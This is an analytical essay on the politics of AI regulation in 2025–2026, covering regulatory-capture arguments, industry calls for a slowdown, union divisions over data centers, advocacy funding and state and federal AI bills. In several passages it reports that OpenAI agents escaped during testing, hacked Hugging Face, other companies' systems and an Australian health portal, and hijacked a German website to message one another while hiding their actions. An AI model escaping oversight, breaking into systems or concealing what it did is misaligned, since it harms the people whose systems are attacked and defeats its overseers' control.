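Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for her work on the harms and hype of AI. In an October interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she called fears of extinction overblown and argued that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". She accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing unreliable systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws.

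Courts and consumer agencies can already act against a company that sells AI if it is a faulty product. But legislators who see AI as an unprecedented form of intelligence may think they need new institutions first, and the companies will offer to help design them. Events that week seemed to support Gebru. Company leaders had spent much of September describing catastrophes. At the end of the month, two days before the interview, President Trump and leading technology executives, including Amodei, signed voluntary safety standards at the White House.

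In a November podcast, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he didn't consider climate change the existential risk. He answered that climate change wouldn't kill every human, but AI could. She thinks such warnings from executives carry a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if they don't. Jacob Coxon, who does fear extinction, had noticed the same attitude at Anthropic.

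Her claim about financial motives is harder to test. She told Duran that the companies had been playing up the danger ahead of stock listings and defense contracts, and were now using the danger as an excuse not to list. Anthropic went public two weeks later, but if both listing and not listing count as evidence for her theory, neither can count against it. The theory also doesn't explain MIRI, which sells no AI and wants governments to stop the industry's most valuable work.

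Bender and Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, have seen a natural ally take up a concern of AI risk advocates. In the spring of 2026 Bernie Sanders hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Bender and Hanna devoted a podcast episode to it, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), and described the panel as the latest stop in the senator's "descent into doomerism". Few senators care as much as Sanders does about low-paid workers, so they have reason to mind how he spends his time. But he still campaigns on job losses and has proposed a national moratorium on data centers, so he seems to have added extinction to his older concerns without dropping them.

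The agents that escaped in 2026 were strong evidence against Bender and Hanna's view of what AI can do. Their advice to workers holds up better, because people can lose their jobs to AI even if it is overrated. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, notes that employers already cite AI to justify cutting labor costs, whether or not it can do the work.

The technology journalist Paris Marx made a related case in *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities* (Goodman, 2026), an interview from mid-October, blaming a mix of science fiction and delusion for distracting people from real harms. But by then it was getting hard to say which harms were current. According to Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had hacked into other companies'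 systems, and OpenAI's had also broken into the portal of Australia's public health insurance program. The same break-in would be a present harm to a privacy campaigner and a loss of control to an AI safety researcher.

### The companies ask for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the AI industry to slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, he wrote, and this could outrun people's ability to control it. He also pointed to the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

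- leading AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the idea, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Anthropic is a major customer of his data centers.

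The three executives asked for something different from what the coalition wants. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A supporter of the 2023 letter could reply that companies and governments might have used a pause to set up the evaluators and standards he was now asking for.

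#### Why it strengthened the charge

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, makes the most persuasive version of the regulatory capture argument because his doesn't depend on anyone lying. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but observes that "He is not worried enough to delay going public." In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and Amodei will revise them whenever they hinder the company.

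Karpf looks most closely at the outside evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines, whereas Anthropic was inviting its own evaluators. He also asks who would pay them. If people with a stake in Anthropic matched its salaries, the evaluators would depend on the company's backers. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf expects the evaluators' relationship with Anthropic to resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its accountants at Arthur Andersen.

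Anthropic's executives also asked the US government for new laws. Sarah Heck, the company's policy chief, wanted laws that would require testing of the most advanced models, allow unsafe ones to be blocked, and end sales of the best chips to countries such as China. The table compares what Anthropic could gain and lose from the main proposals.

| Proposal | Possible gain for Anthropic | Possible cost to Anthropic |
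|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in every leading company | Anthropic has already agreed, so rivals would have to follow. | Evaluators could report its failures. |
| Required testing, with power to block unsafe models | Smaller rivals and open-source developers might struggle to comply. | The government could block Anthropic's own models. |
| Agreed limits on the pace of progress | The leading companies would keep their lead. | Anthropic would delay products it could sell. |
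| No sales of the best chips to China | Chinese rivals would fall further behind. | Almost nothing, because other companies sell the chips. |

The chip proposal is the easiest to explain as self-interest, although many people with no stake in Anthropic support it, including Bannon. The proposed power to block models is the hardest to explain that way. Karpf says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, which is unfair to a company asking for a law that could stop its own releases. But a regulator friendly to the industry might never use that power, and no such law existed when Amodei wrote.

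The timing made people suspicious too. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), an Associated Press story, suggested that the companies wanted to advance political goals before the midterm elections and reassure investors before their stock listings. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, thought the public was too frightened of AI for executives to keep opposing every rule. In the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, she said their next best move was "to place yourself in the driver's seat". OpenAI's record supports her, because while Altman asked for a slowdown, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had given heavily to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes supporters of strict AI regulation.

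Companies can also capture regulators without mentioning extinction. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, describes lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers, political donations, and jobs for former policymakers. A company could do all of this while insisting its products are safe. Silencing people who warn of extinction would therefore do little to prevent capture.

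#### Why it weakened the charge for others

Some people drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, told Democracy Now! that there were many reasons to be cynical about the company leaders, but he thought they sincerely feared losing control of AI. Bourgon wants to stop their work, so he has little reason to flatter them, though he benefits when powerful people repeat his warnings.

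The companies' employees had also spoken up before their bosses did. More than 1,000 of them endorsed pacing in July, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Many probably own shares, so a slowdown could cost them money. In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. All of this could be part of a sales campaign, but such a campaign would be expensive.

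The warnings also brought political trouble. Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that Trump resisted a slowdown and lashed out at Anthropic. If Amodei was trying to win over the officials who would regulate Anthropic, his early efforts had antagonized the president.

In November, Amodei (2026) conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that how dangerous AI becomes is largely up to its developers and the societies that govern them, which AI ethics scholars had long argued. But unlike those scholars, he thinks careful people should build the technology.

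People on the right also allege regulatory capture, but they want less regulation. In an interview carried by the public broadcaster TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar attributed the charge to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI. Another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Gebru wants to hold companies responsible for the harm their products do, while these investors mostly want governments to leave AI alone. A legislator who hears both camps warn of regulatory capture could easily conclude that it is safest to pass nothing.

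#### Distrust the companies, believe the danger

Two days after Amodei's essay, the digital rights group Fight for the Future, known for its campaigns against surveillance, published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The group's director, Evan Greer, said "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say," but she thought people should believe them about the danger. She used an expletive to dismiss the executives' belief that they are the best people to write AI policy, and wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected.

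Greer could believe the most alarming claim made by people she distrusted without relying on their word, because the OpenAI agents had already hacked Hugging Face. Her position also avoids a weakness in the capture argument, which can help a legislator decide whom to exclude from discussions but not judge how dangerous AI is.

Greer also wants rules that don't undermine open-source models or favor the largest companies, which may bring her into conflict with AI safety advocates. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall it. A regulator with the power to block dangerous models would therefore probably be strictest about such releases. That would benefit companies that keep their models private, even if nobody had lobbied for it.

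### Can the left work with Bannon?

Leigh Phillips urged readers of Jacobin to take AI risk seriously, in response to skepticism from fellow leftists. He understood their suspicion, since Silicon Valley had already hyped cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and activists had pressing complaints about data centers and the treatment of data workers in poor countries. But he thought the left should confront the dangers of AI through both union power and regulation, without treating whistleblowers as "tech bros" or construction workers as class traitors.

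Some socialists object to the far right's involvement in the coalition. In *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026), Joseph Kishore condemned Sanders and two union presidents, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, for appearing on the same platform as Bannon. Amy Kremer, whose earlier organization had arranged the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021, also took part. Kishore argued that the event made the far right respectable and diverted workers' anger at Trump.

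Bannon gains respectability from standing beside Sanders, whether or not Congress ever passes an AI law. That respectability may harm people who had no say in the alliance. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who spoke at the Assembly, has promised to deport immigrants, some of whom belong to the unions whose leaders were on the same program. McKibben turned down an alliance with social conservatives on genetic engineering in 2003, when the stakes for American democracy looked lower.

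Supporters of the coalition can answer that they need votes from both parties. The treaty with China that Sanders wants would need 67 Senate votes if submitted as a formal treaty, and neither party has held that many seats in decades. Sanders can also speak at the same event as Bannon without endorsing his views on immigration. Kishore, however, complained that Tegmark introduced the two men in nearly identical terms, as people brave enough to speak truth to power. An organizer who wants both men to attend would find it hard to introduce one of them as a threat to democracy.

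The World Socialist Web Site would probably have attacked Sanders and the union leaders even without Bannon, since it regards them as obstacles to a workers' movement. But someone much closer to Sanders could share its objection to Bannon and might prefer to campaign for the same AI bill separately from him.

### Unions and data centers

Building trades unions have the most concrete reason to resist some of the coalition's allies. Mills Rodrigo reports that private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, fell by nearly 8 percent in the year to June 2026. In July, data center spending reached a record $6.5 billion and accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction.

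About a third of data center construction uses union labor, three times the industry's usual rate, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). In April the building trades' national federation signed a labor agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for a site in Michigan. About 700 union members were soon working there, and thousands more were expected. In May the electricians' union, the IBEW, urged its members to lobby Congress against any ban on building data centers.

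Building data centers gives electricians work now, while most of the jobs that AI threatens have not yet been lost and belong to other people. Two union leaders took opposite positions on data centers, each in line with their members' interests. Don Slaiman of the IBEW's Local 26, near Washington, argued in the *New York Times* in August that the public should support data centers if it wants to keep streaming films and talking to chatbots. His local had taken on hundreds of apprentices. Tyler Turner, the president of a union for office workers, replied in *The Guardian* that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible.

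Jacobin suggests a bargain in which building trades use their position to demand job protection for other workers and a share of the profits. AI companies want to build quickly, so a strike or a refusal to sign could cost them a great deal. But they can also hire nonunion labor, as Meta has tried to do. An electrician would risk a well-paid job now to protect an office worker's job in a few years.

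The American Federation of Teachers is also in an awkward position. It has partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train educators in using AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled his proposed data center moratorium, but said over the summer that the union didn't support one.

Labor's national leaders have stayed cautious about data centers while public opposition has grown. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, opposition to local data centers rose from 49 percent in March to 61 percent in July. Mills Rodrigo argues that the AFL-CIO is giving up a chance to turn this opposition into a wider campaign over AI. That may be true, but the federation could lose members if it picks a side. The coalition has avoided the same problem by leaving data centers out of its declaration.

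### Resilience first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, reject both positions offered in the public debate, the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defense of the status quo. They think AI is transformative and will improve quickly, but that its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change, which will be slowly. They want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

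They think AI is more than autocomplete and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they're right, a ban on superintelligence would use scarce political effort on something that may not arrive, while hospitals, courts and software companies stayed unprepared for AI that already exists.

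Their argument is strongest for harms that depend on adoption. A bank can take years to reorganize its work around a new tool, which gives regulators and employees time to respond. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for the victim to adopt anything. It is also easy to check whether a break-in worked, so AI may become good at hacking long before it can run a company.

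Resilience would still help in that case, because better-protected systems are harder for a swarm of agents to take over. Building resilience resembles the protective half of Bostrom's 2002 proposal for differential technological development. People who want a halt could support all of it, but they would add that no amount of preparation is likely to hold back a superintelligence. Kapoor and his colleagues would answer that nobody has shown one is coming.

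### Safety advocates who fear their allies

Some AI safety advocates agree with the coalition about superintelligence but worry about what populist allies will ask for. Stopping a data center in Virginia may only move it to Texas or abroad. MIRI's draft treaty would gather chips in places that inspectors can monitor, while local bans could scatter them. Safety advocates could therefore help win a popular campaign that leaves just as many chips but makes them harder to monitor. Still, construction delays do slow companies down, and advocates who refuse to help oppose data centers can't expect local residents to support a treaty.

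Others stay out because they fear that AI safety will become one party's cause. Johnston's research suggests that avoiding populists wouldn't have prevented this. He found that Twitter accounts tied AI safety to the "woke left" and to a "doomer cult" much more often right after Coxon resigned on September 8, a week before Sanders and Bannon appeared at the Assembly. Critics used a partisan label even though Coxon had worked inside AI companies and was complaining about them. An alliance that includes Bannon may even make that label harder to apply.

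### Who funds whom?

Critics on both the right and the far left describe the coalition as an influence campaign that rich donors paid for. They have a case, since the Future of Life Institute organized the coalition's main efforts and funds one of its members, PauseAI. The World Socialist Web Site points out that speakers at the Assembly denounced "oligarchs" even though billionaires provide its organizer's budget.

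| Organization | What it wants | Reported money | Known donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | $10 million in 2015 and about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021 | Elon Musk, then Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum |
| Guardrails Alliance | More AI regulation | About $5 million in 2026 | Technology workers, unions and parents |
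| Leading the Future | Lighter AI regulation | More than $100 million | Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others |

These totals aren't directly comparable, because the institute gives grants and has to make its money last, while a super PAC exists to spend on elections. The industry's side has had far more money for elections, with Leading the Future holding at least twenty times as much as the Guardrails Alliance. The gap looks very different if you count everything AI safety donors have given to research and advocacy, which may be why each side prefers its own way of counting.

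The donors' interests matter as much as the amounts. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz have money in AI companies and stand to gain from light regulation. Buterin made his fortune outside AI and has no equally obvious stake in a ban. Musk is harder to classify because he paid for early AI safety work and now runs an AI company.

Critics have also questioned the institute's judgment. In 2022 it offered $100,000 to a foundation connected with *Nya Dagbladet*, a Swedish outlet that the World Socialist Web Site accuses of promoting antisemitic conspiracy theories. The institute later withdrew the offer. The offer is a fair reason to question how the institute chooses partners, but it doesn't affect whether superintelligence is dangerous.

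Johnston turned the accusation back on the accusers. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets attacking AI safety advocates, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine arguments. Much of the activity came from an overlapping network that included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the White House. One of the nine arguments was that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary. This matches part of Gebru's position but omits her demand that those laws be enforced.

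Johnston's evidence shows who took part in the backlash better than it shows who organized it. He searched for hostile posts and looked at who wrote them, so he can't say how common such views were among people with no connection to the industry. He did find some posts from such people, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. Johnston founded an AI watchdog group and isn't neutral, but he concedes that AI safety groups are numerous and well funded, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism.

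## What has the coalition won and lost in law since 2025?

The coalition's members have been better at protecting AI laws than at winning new ones. In 2025 and 2026 they helped stop Congress from overriding the states' AI laws, although state officials and child safety advocates probably did more. California and New York passed laws on advanced AI, but only after legislators dropped the strictest provisions. By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on advanced AI, but none had become law. A series of alarming incidents explains those bills better than the coalition's campaigning does. The European Union postponed much of its existing comprehensive AI law.

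### The fight over state laws

Preemption means a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies that sell AI nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. If Congress overrides state laws without passing rules of its own, these companies would have very few rules to follow.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The provision covered state laws regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", according to PolitiFact. AI safety groups would have lost any state rules on advanced models, civil rights groups laws on biased hiring software, and parents laws on chatbots.

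Republicans used a budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps measures out of such bills unless they mainly concern federal money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee tried to get around the rule by tying the moratorium to broadband funding. States would have to comply to get a share of the money, so governors faced a choice between rural internet access and their own AI laws.

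State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against it, and the progressive group Demand Progress organized a letter from more than a hundred organizations. Steve Bannon also campaigned against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, agreed to a five-year version but withdrew her support a day later. She objected that companies could continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", as quoted by the Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

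Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than that margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. The coalition can't take credit for the result, because the Future of Life Institute didn't publish its superintelligence statement until October. Bannon and Demand Progress later worked with the institute, but the governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, and Blackburn was concerned about children and artists. Without Blackburn and the state officials, the moratorium might well have survived in some form.

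House Republican leaders tried again that November. They considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress, but gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but spare those protecting children.

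A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so they stayed in force until a court or Congress acted. The order's exception for children suggests that protecting children was the coalition cause the White House least wanted to fight.

#### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have had to publish plans for managing risk. Obernolte and Trahan argued for a single national framework in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

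The draft could have overridden state laws on the developers of advanced models but would have left laws on companion chatbots in place, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. AI safety groups now stood to lose the most in state law and gain the most in federal law, while the laws many parents cared about looked safe. Such an offer could easily have split the coalition.

Several groups rejected the draft for different reasons. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected that it ignored discrimination. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, one of the group's vice presidents, warned in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) that people could lose jobs and housing, or even go to prison, because of faulty AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but still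 opposed preemption, according to a story carried by ArcaMax. He defended state laws on child safety and consumer protection, which have little to do with superintelligence. His opposition is better evidence of an alliance than appearing together at events, because he rejected a draft that offered part of what his own side wanted.

More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states also signed a letter against preemption, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework so far for advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its preemption provisions.

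Industry groups also opposed the draft, as did labor and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft might have failed even if every safety group had supported it.

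Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for advanced models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that many Democrats still considered that a nonstarter. Meanwhile, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws in exchange for imposing a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

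By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws, and the two rival bills don't override them either. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The coalition's members deserve some credit, along with the state officials who had fought off preemption for a year and a half.

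But the victory may make a federal law harder to pass. Many Republicans wanted preemption in return for federal rules, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill. The policy analyst Adam Thierer said in October that there would be no effective compromise without preemption. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but they will need Republican votes in the Senate and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

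### What California and New York gave up

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, new bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed the California bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and its ban on releasing dangerous models.

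New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order, once legislators had agreed to amend it.

| Provision | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits in California | Every year from 2030 | No requirement |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm in New York | Developers may not release them | No ban |
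| Maximum fine in New York | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's maximum fine is also $1 million per violation. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so each fine is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue. A careless company could treat that as a minor expense. The rules probably work better through publicity, because a company that breaks its own published safety plan gives journalists and investors a specific failure to criticize.

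Some of the surviving provisions turned out to be useful. Both states treat a model's deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring as a critical safety incident, but the federal draft of June 2026 omitted this, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A few weeks after that draft, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and tried to hide what they had done. The federal draft was broader in another respect, because incidents could be reportable even if they caused no actual harm.

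Campaign groups helped pass SB 53. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, as they had SB 1047, and both later sent people to New Orleans. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and an expert panel Newsom had appointed recommended more transparency. But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill with many of the same supporters, so the concessions in SB 53 probably mattered most. New York's governor demanded concessions too.

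Child safety cases led to a separate law, SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, two weeks after SB 53. It requires companion chatbots to respond safely to users who talk about suicide. Families can sue companies that violate it, while only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. Legislators seem more willing to let people sue when they have met a mother who lost a son than when the victims are hypothetical. But the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter chatbot bill that parents had supported and companies had opposed.

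### What changed President Trump's policy?

Federal policy changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. For months before that, Bullock writes, Trump administration officials had dismissed the security risks of AI and tried to override state safety laws. In June the president signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary 30-day government review. The Commerce Department later used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

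At the end of September, two weeks after the Pro-Human Assembly, Trump and technology executives signed the voluntary safety standards. The coalition wanted something much stronger, since a company can abandon a voluntary standard without breaking a law. Bannon had called for executive action around then, so he may have helped. But Trump also had reasons to act that didn't depend on the coalition, since the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had just asked for a slowdown and OpenAI's agents had been in the news for weeks.

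Trump then created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Hashim and colleagues report that it has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. California had dropped outside audits from SB 53 to get it passed. A year later, the White House was asking for such audits, though it had opposed state safety laws. It most likely changed its position because of new information about what the models could do.

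Congress moved more slowly. In early September, Irwin (2026) asked people on Capitol Hill whether Congress would respond to the escaped agents. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* reports that they politely brushed her off. The Senate was in recess, and members were busy with the midterms, a budget bill and the Iran war. Twenty representatives had asked for public hearings, but no committee seemed to be planning one. That same week, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board for one another, though company officials had known about it for weeks.

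### The bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on artificial superintelligence on September 3. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for one, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). According to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a new cabinet-level agency would monitor advanced AI, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and enforce the ban. Companies that broke it would face a "corporate death penalty", and people could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence in other countries.

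Sanders and Casar want their ban to be permanent. This goes further than the October 2025 statement, which would allow superintelligence if its two conditions were met.

A more immediate problem is that the bill's definition of superintelligence might cover a product already on sale. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. Many researchers would call that artificial general intelligence, a lower bar than what most people mean by superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as general intelligence. If he was right, the bill might ban Astra. The definition also includes any system that someone could easily modify to reach human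 level, so developers might not know whether an existing model was legal.

The coalition has its best claim to influence here. Sanders had appeared with Max Tegmark in the spring, and he and Casar spoke at the Assembly 12 days after announcing the bill. But their announcement relies mainly on the escaped agents and on earlier promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop if their models became too dangerous to control. Hashim and Irwin call the ban "a radical position that is nevertheless gaining traction", though the bill had no realistic chance of passing in 2026.

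Sanders had used safety arguments before to support a policy with a different constituency. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centers, which his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity".

### Money and votes

Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, ran for Congress in 2026 and lost in the June primary. Leading the Future, the super PAC funded by AI investors and executives, had named him as its first target. The Guardrails Alliance launched only days before the primary, and Constantin reported that its first fight would be in New York.

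The defeat was a setback for safety advocates because it could frighten other state legislators thinking of writing similar bills. It is weaker evidence of what the public thinks of AI, because Bores was running in a crowded Democratic primary in Manhattan, where voters had many other reasons to prefer one of his rivals. He still spoke at the Assembly in September.

The Guardrails Alliance had far less money than Leading the Future. Public First Action, another pro-regulation group, had more than the Guardrails Alliance, including $20 million that Anthropic gave it in February. Counting that donation with the Guardrails Alliance's money cuts the industry's funding advantage from about twenty to one to about four to one. These figures leave out other groups and later donations, so they don't measure each side's final spending. But an AI company paid for much of the early campaign for regulation,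 which is evidence against the view that the companies are the coalition's common enemy.

In October, Guardrails Action threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI didn't seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. But voters often turn against the president's party in midterms, so Democrats might have won Congress without AI as an issue, and pro-safety groups may have backed winners without helping them much.

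Voters have passed local ballot measures against data centers, which Mills Rodrigo sees as evidence of real political momentum. These were the clearest electoral victories over the AI industry, but the coalition had left data centers out of its declaration.

### Three bills and the coalition's demands

The three main bills on advanced AI would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan sponsors the revised FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, sponsors the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

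| Coalition demand | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence without scientific agreement and public support | No ban | No ban | No ban, but the government could limit how fast AI capabilities grow |
| Testing before release | Independent organizations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations evaluate models, and developers need approval to release them | Government evaluators work inside companies and test models against government standards |
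| No AI that improves itself without human control | No direct limit | No direct limit | The government could require human oversight of AI research |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency powers almost immediately |

**Superintelligence** is the largest gap in the bills. None of them addresses whether the public wants it, though the MONITOR Act would let officials refuse each new model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what AI safety advocates want because it could effectively stop companies from fully automating AI research. It would also apply before a company used a model internally. Testing only before public release might be too late, since OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was still testing them.

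The SAFE AI Act would hold developers responsible when their models take unintended actions against other people or companies. Trahan put liability in a separate bill in October. The coalition's declaration goes further, calling for criminal penalties for executives in some cases. Jacobs describes only civil penalties for violations of the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). She also calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

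The coalition's other partners would get less from these three bills, which are mainly about the most advanced models. Congress is handling children and jobs separately. *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, from the Office of Sen. John Curtis, describes a chatbot bill that Schiff and Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced in June. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a public jobs program for people who lose work to AI. Separate bills are easier to write and pass, but they let Congress satisfy one partner and ignore another. A union might not put much effort into a bill that limits automated AI research and does nothing for its members.

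Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take effect only 18 months after it became law, which would be the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

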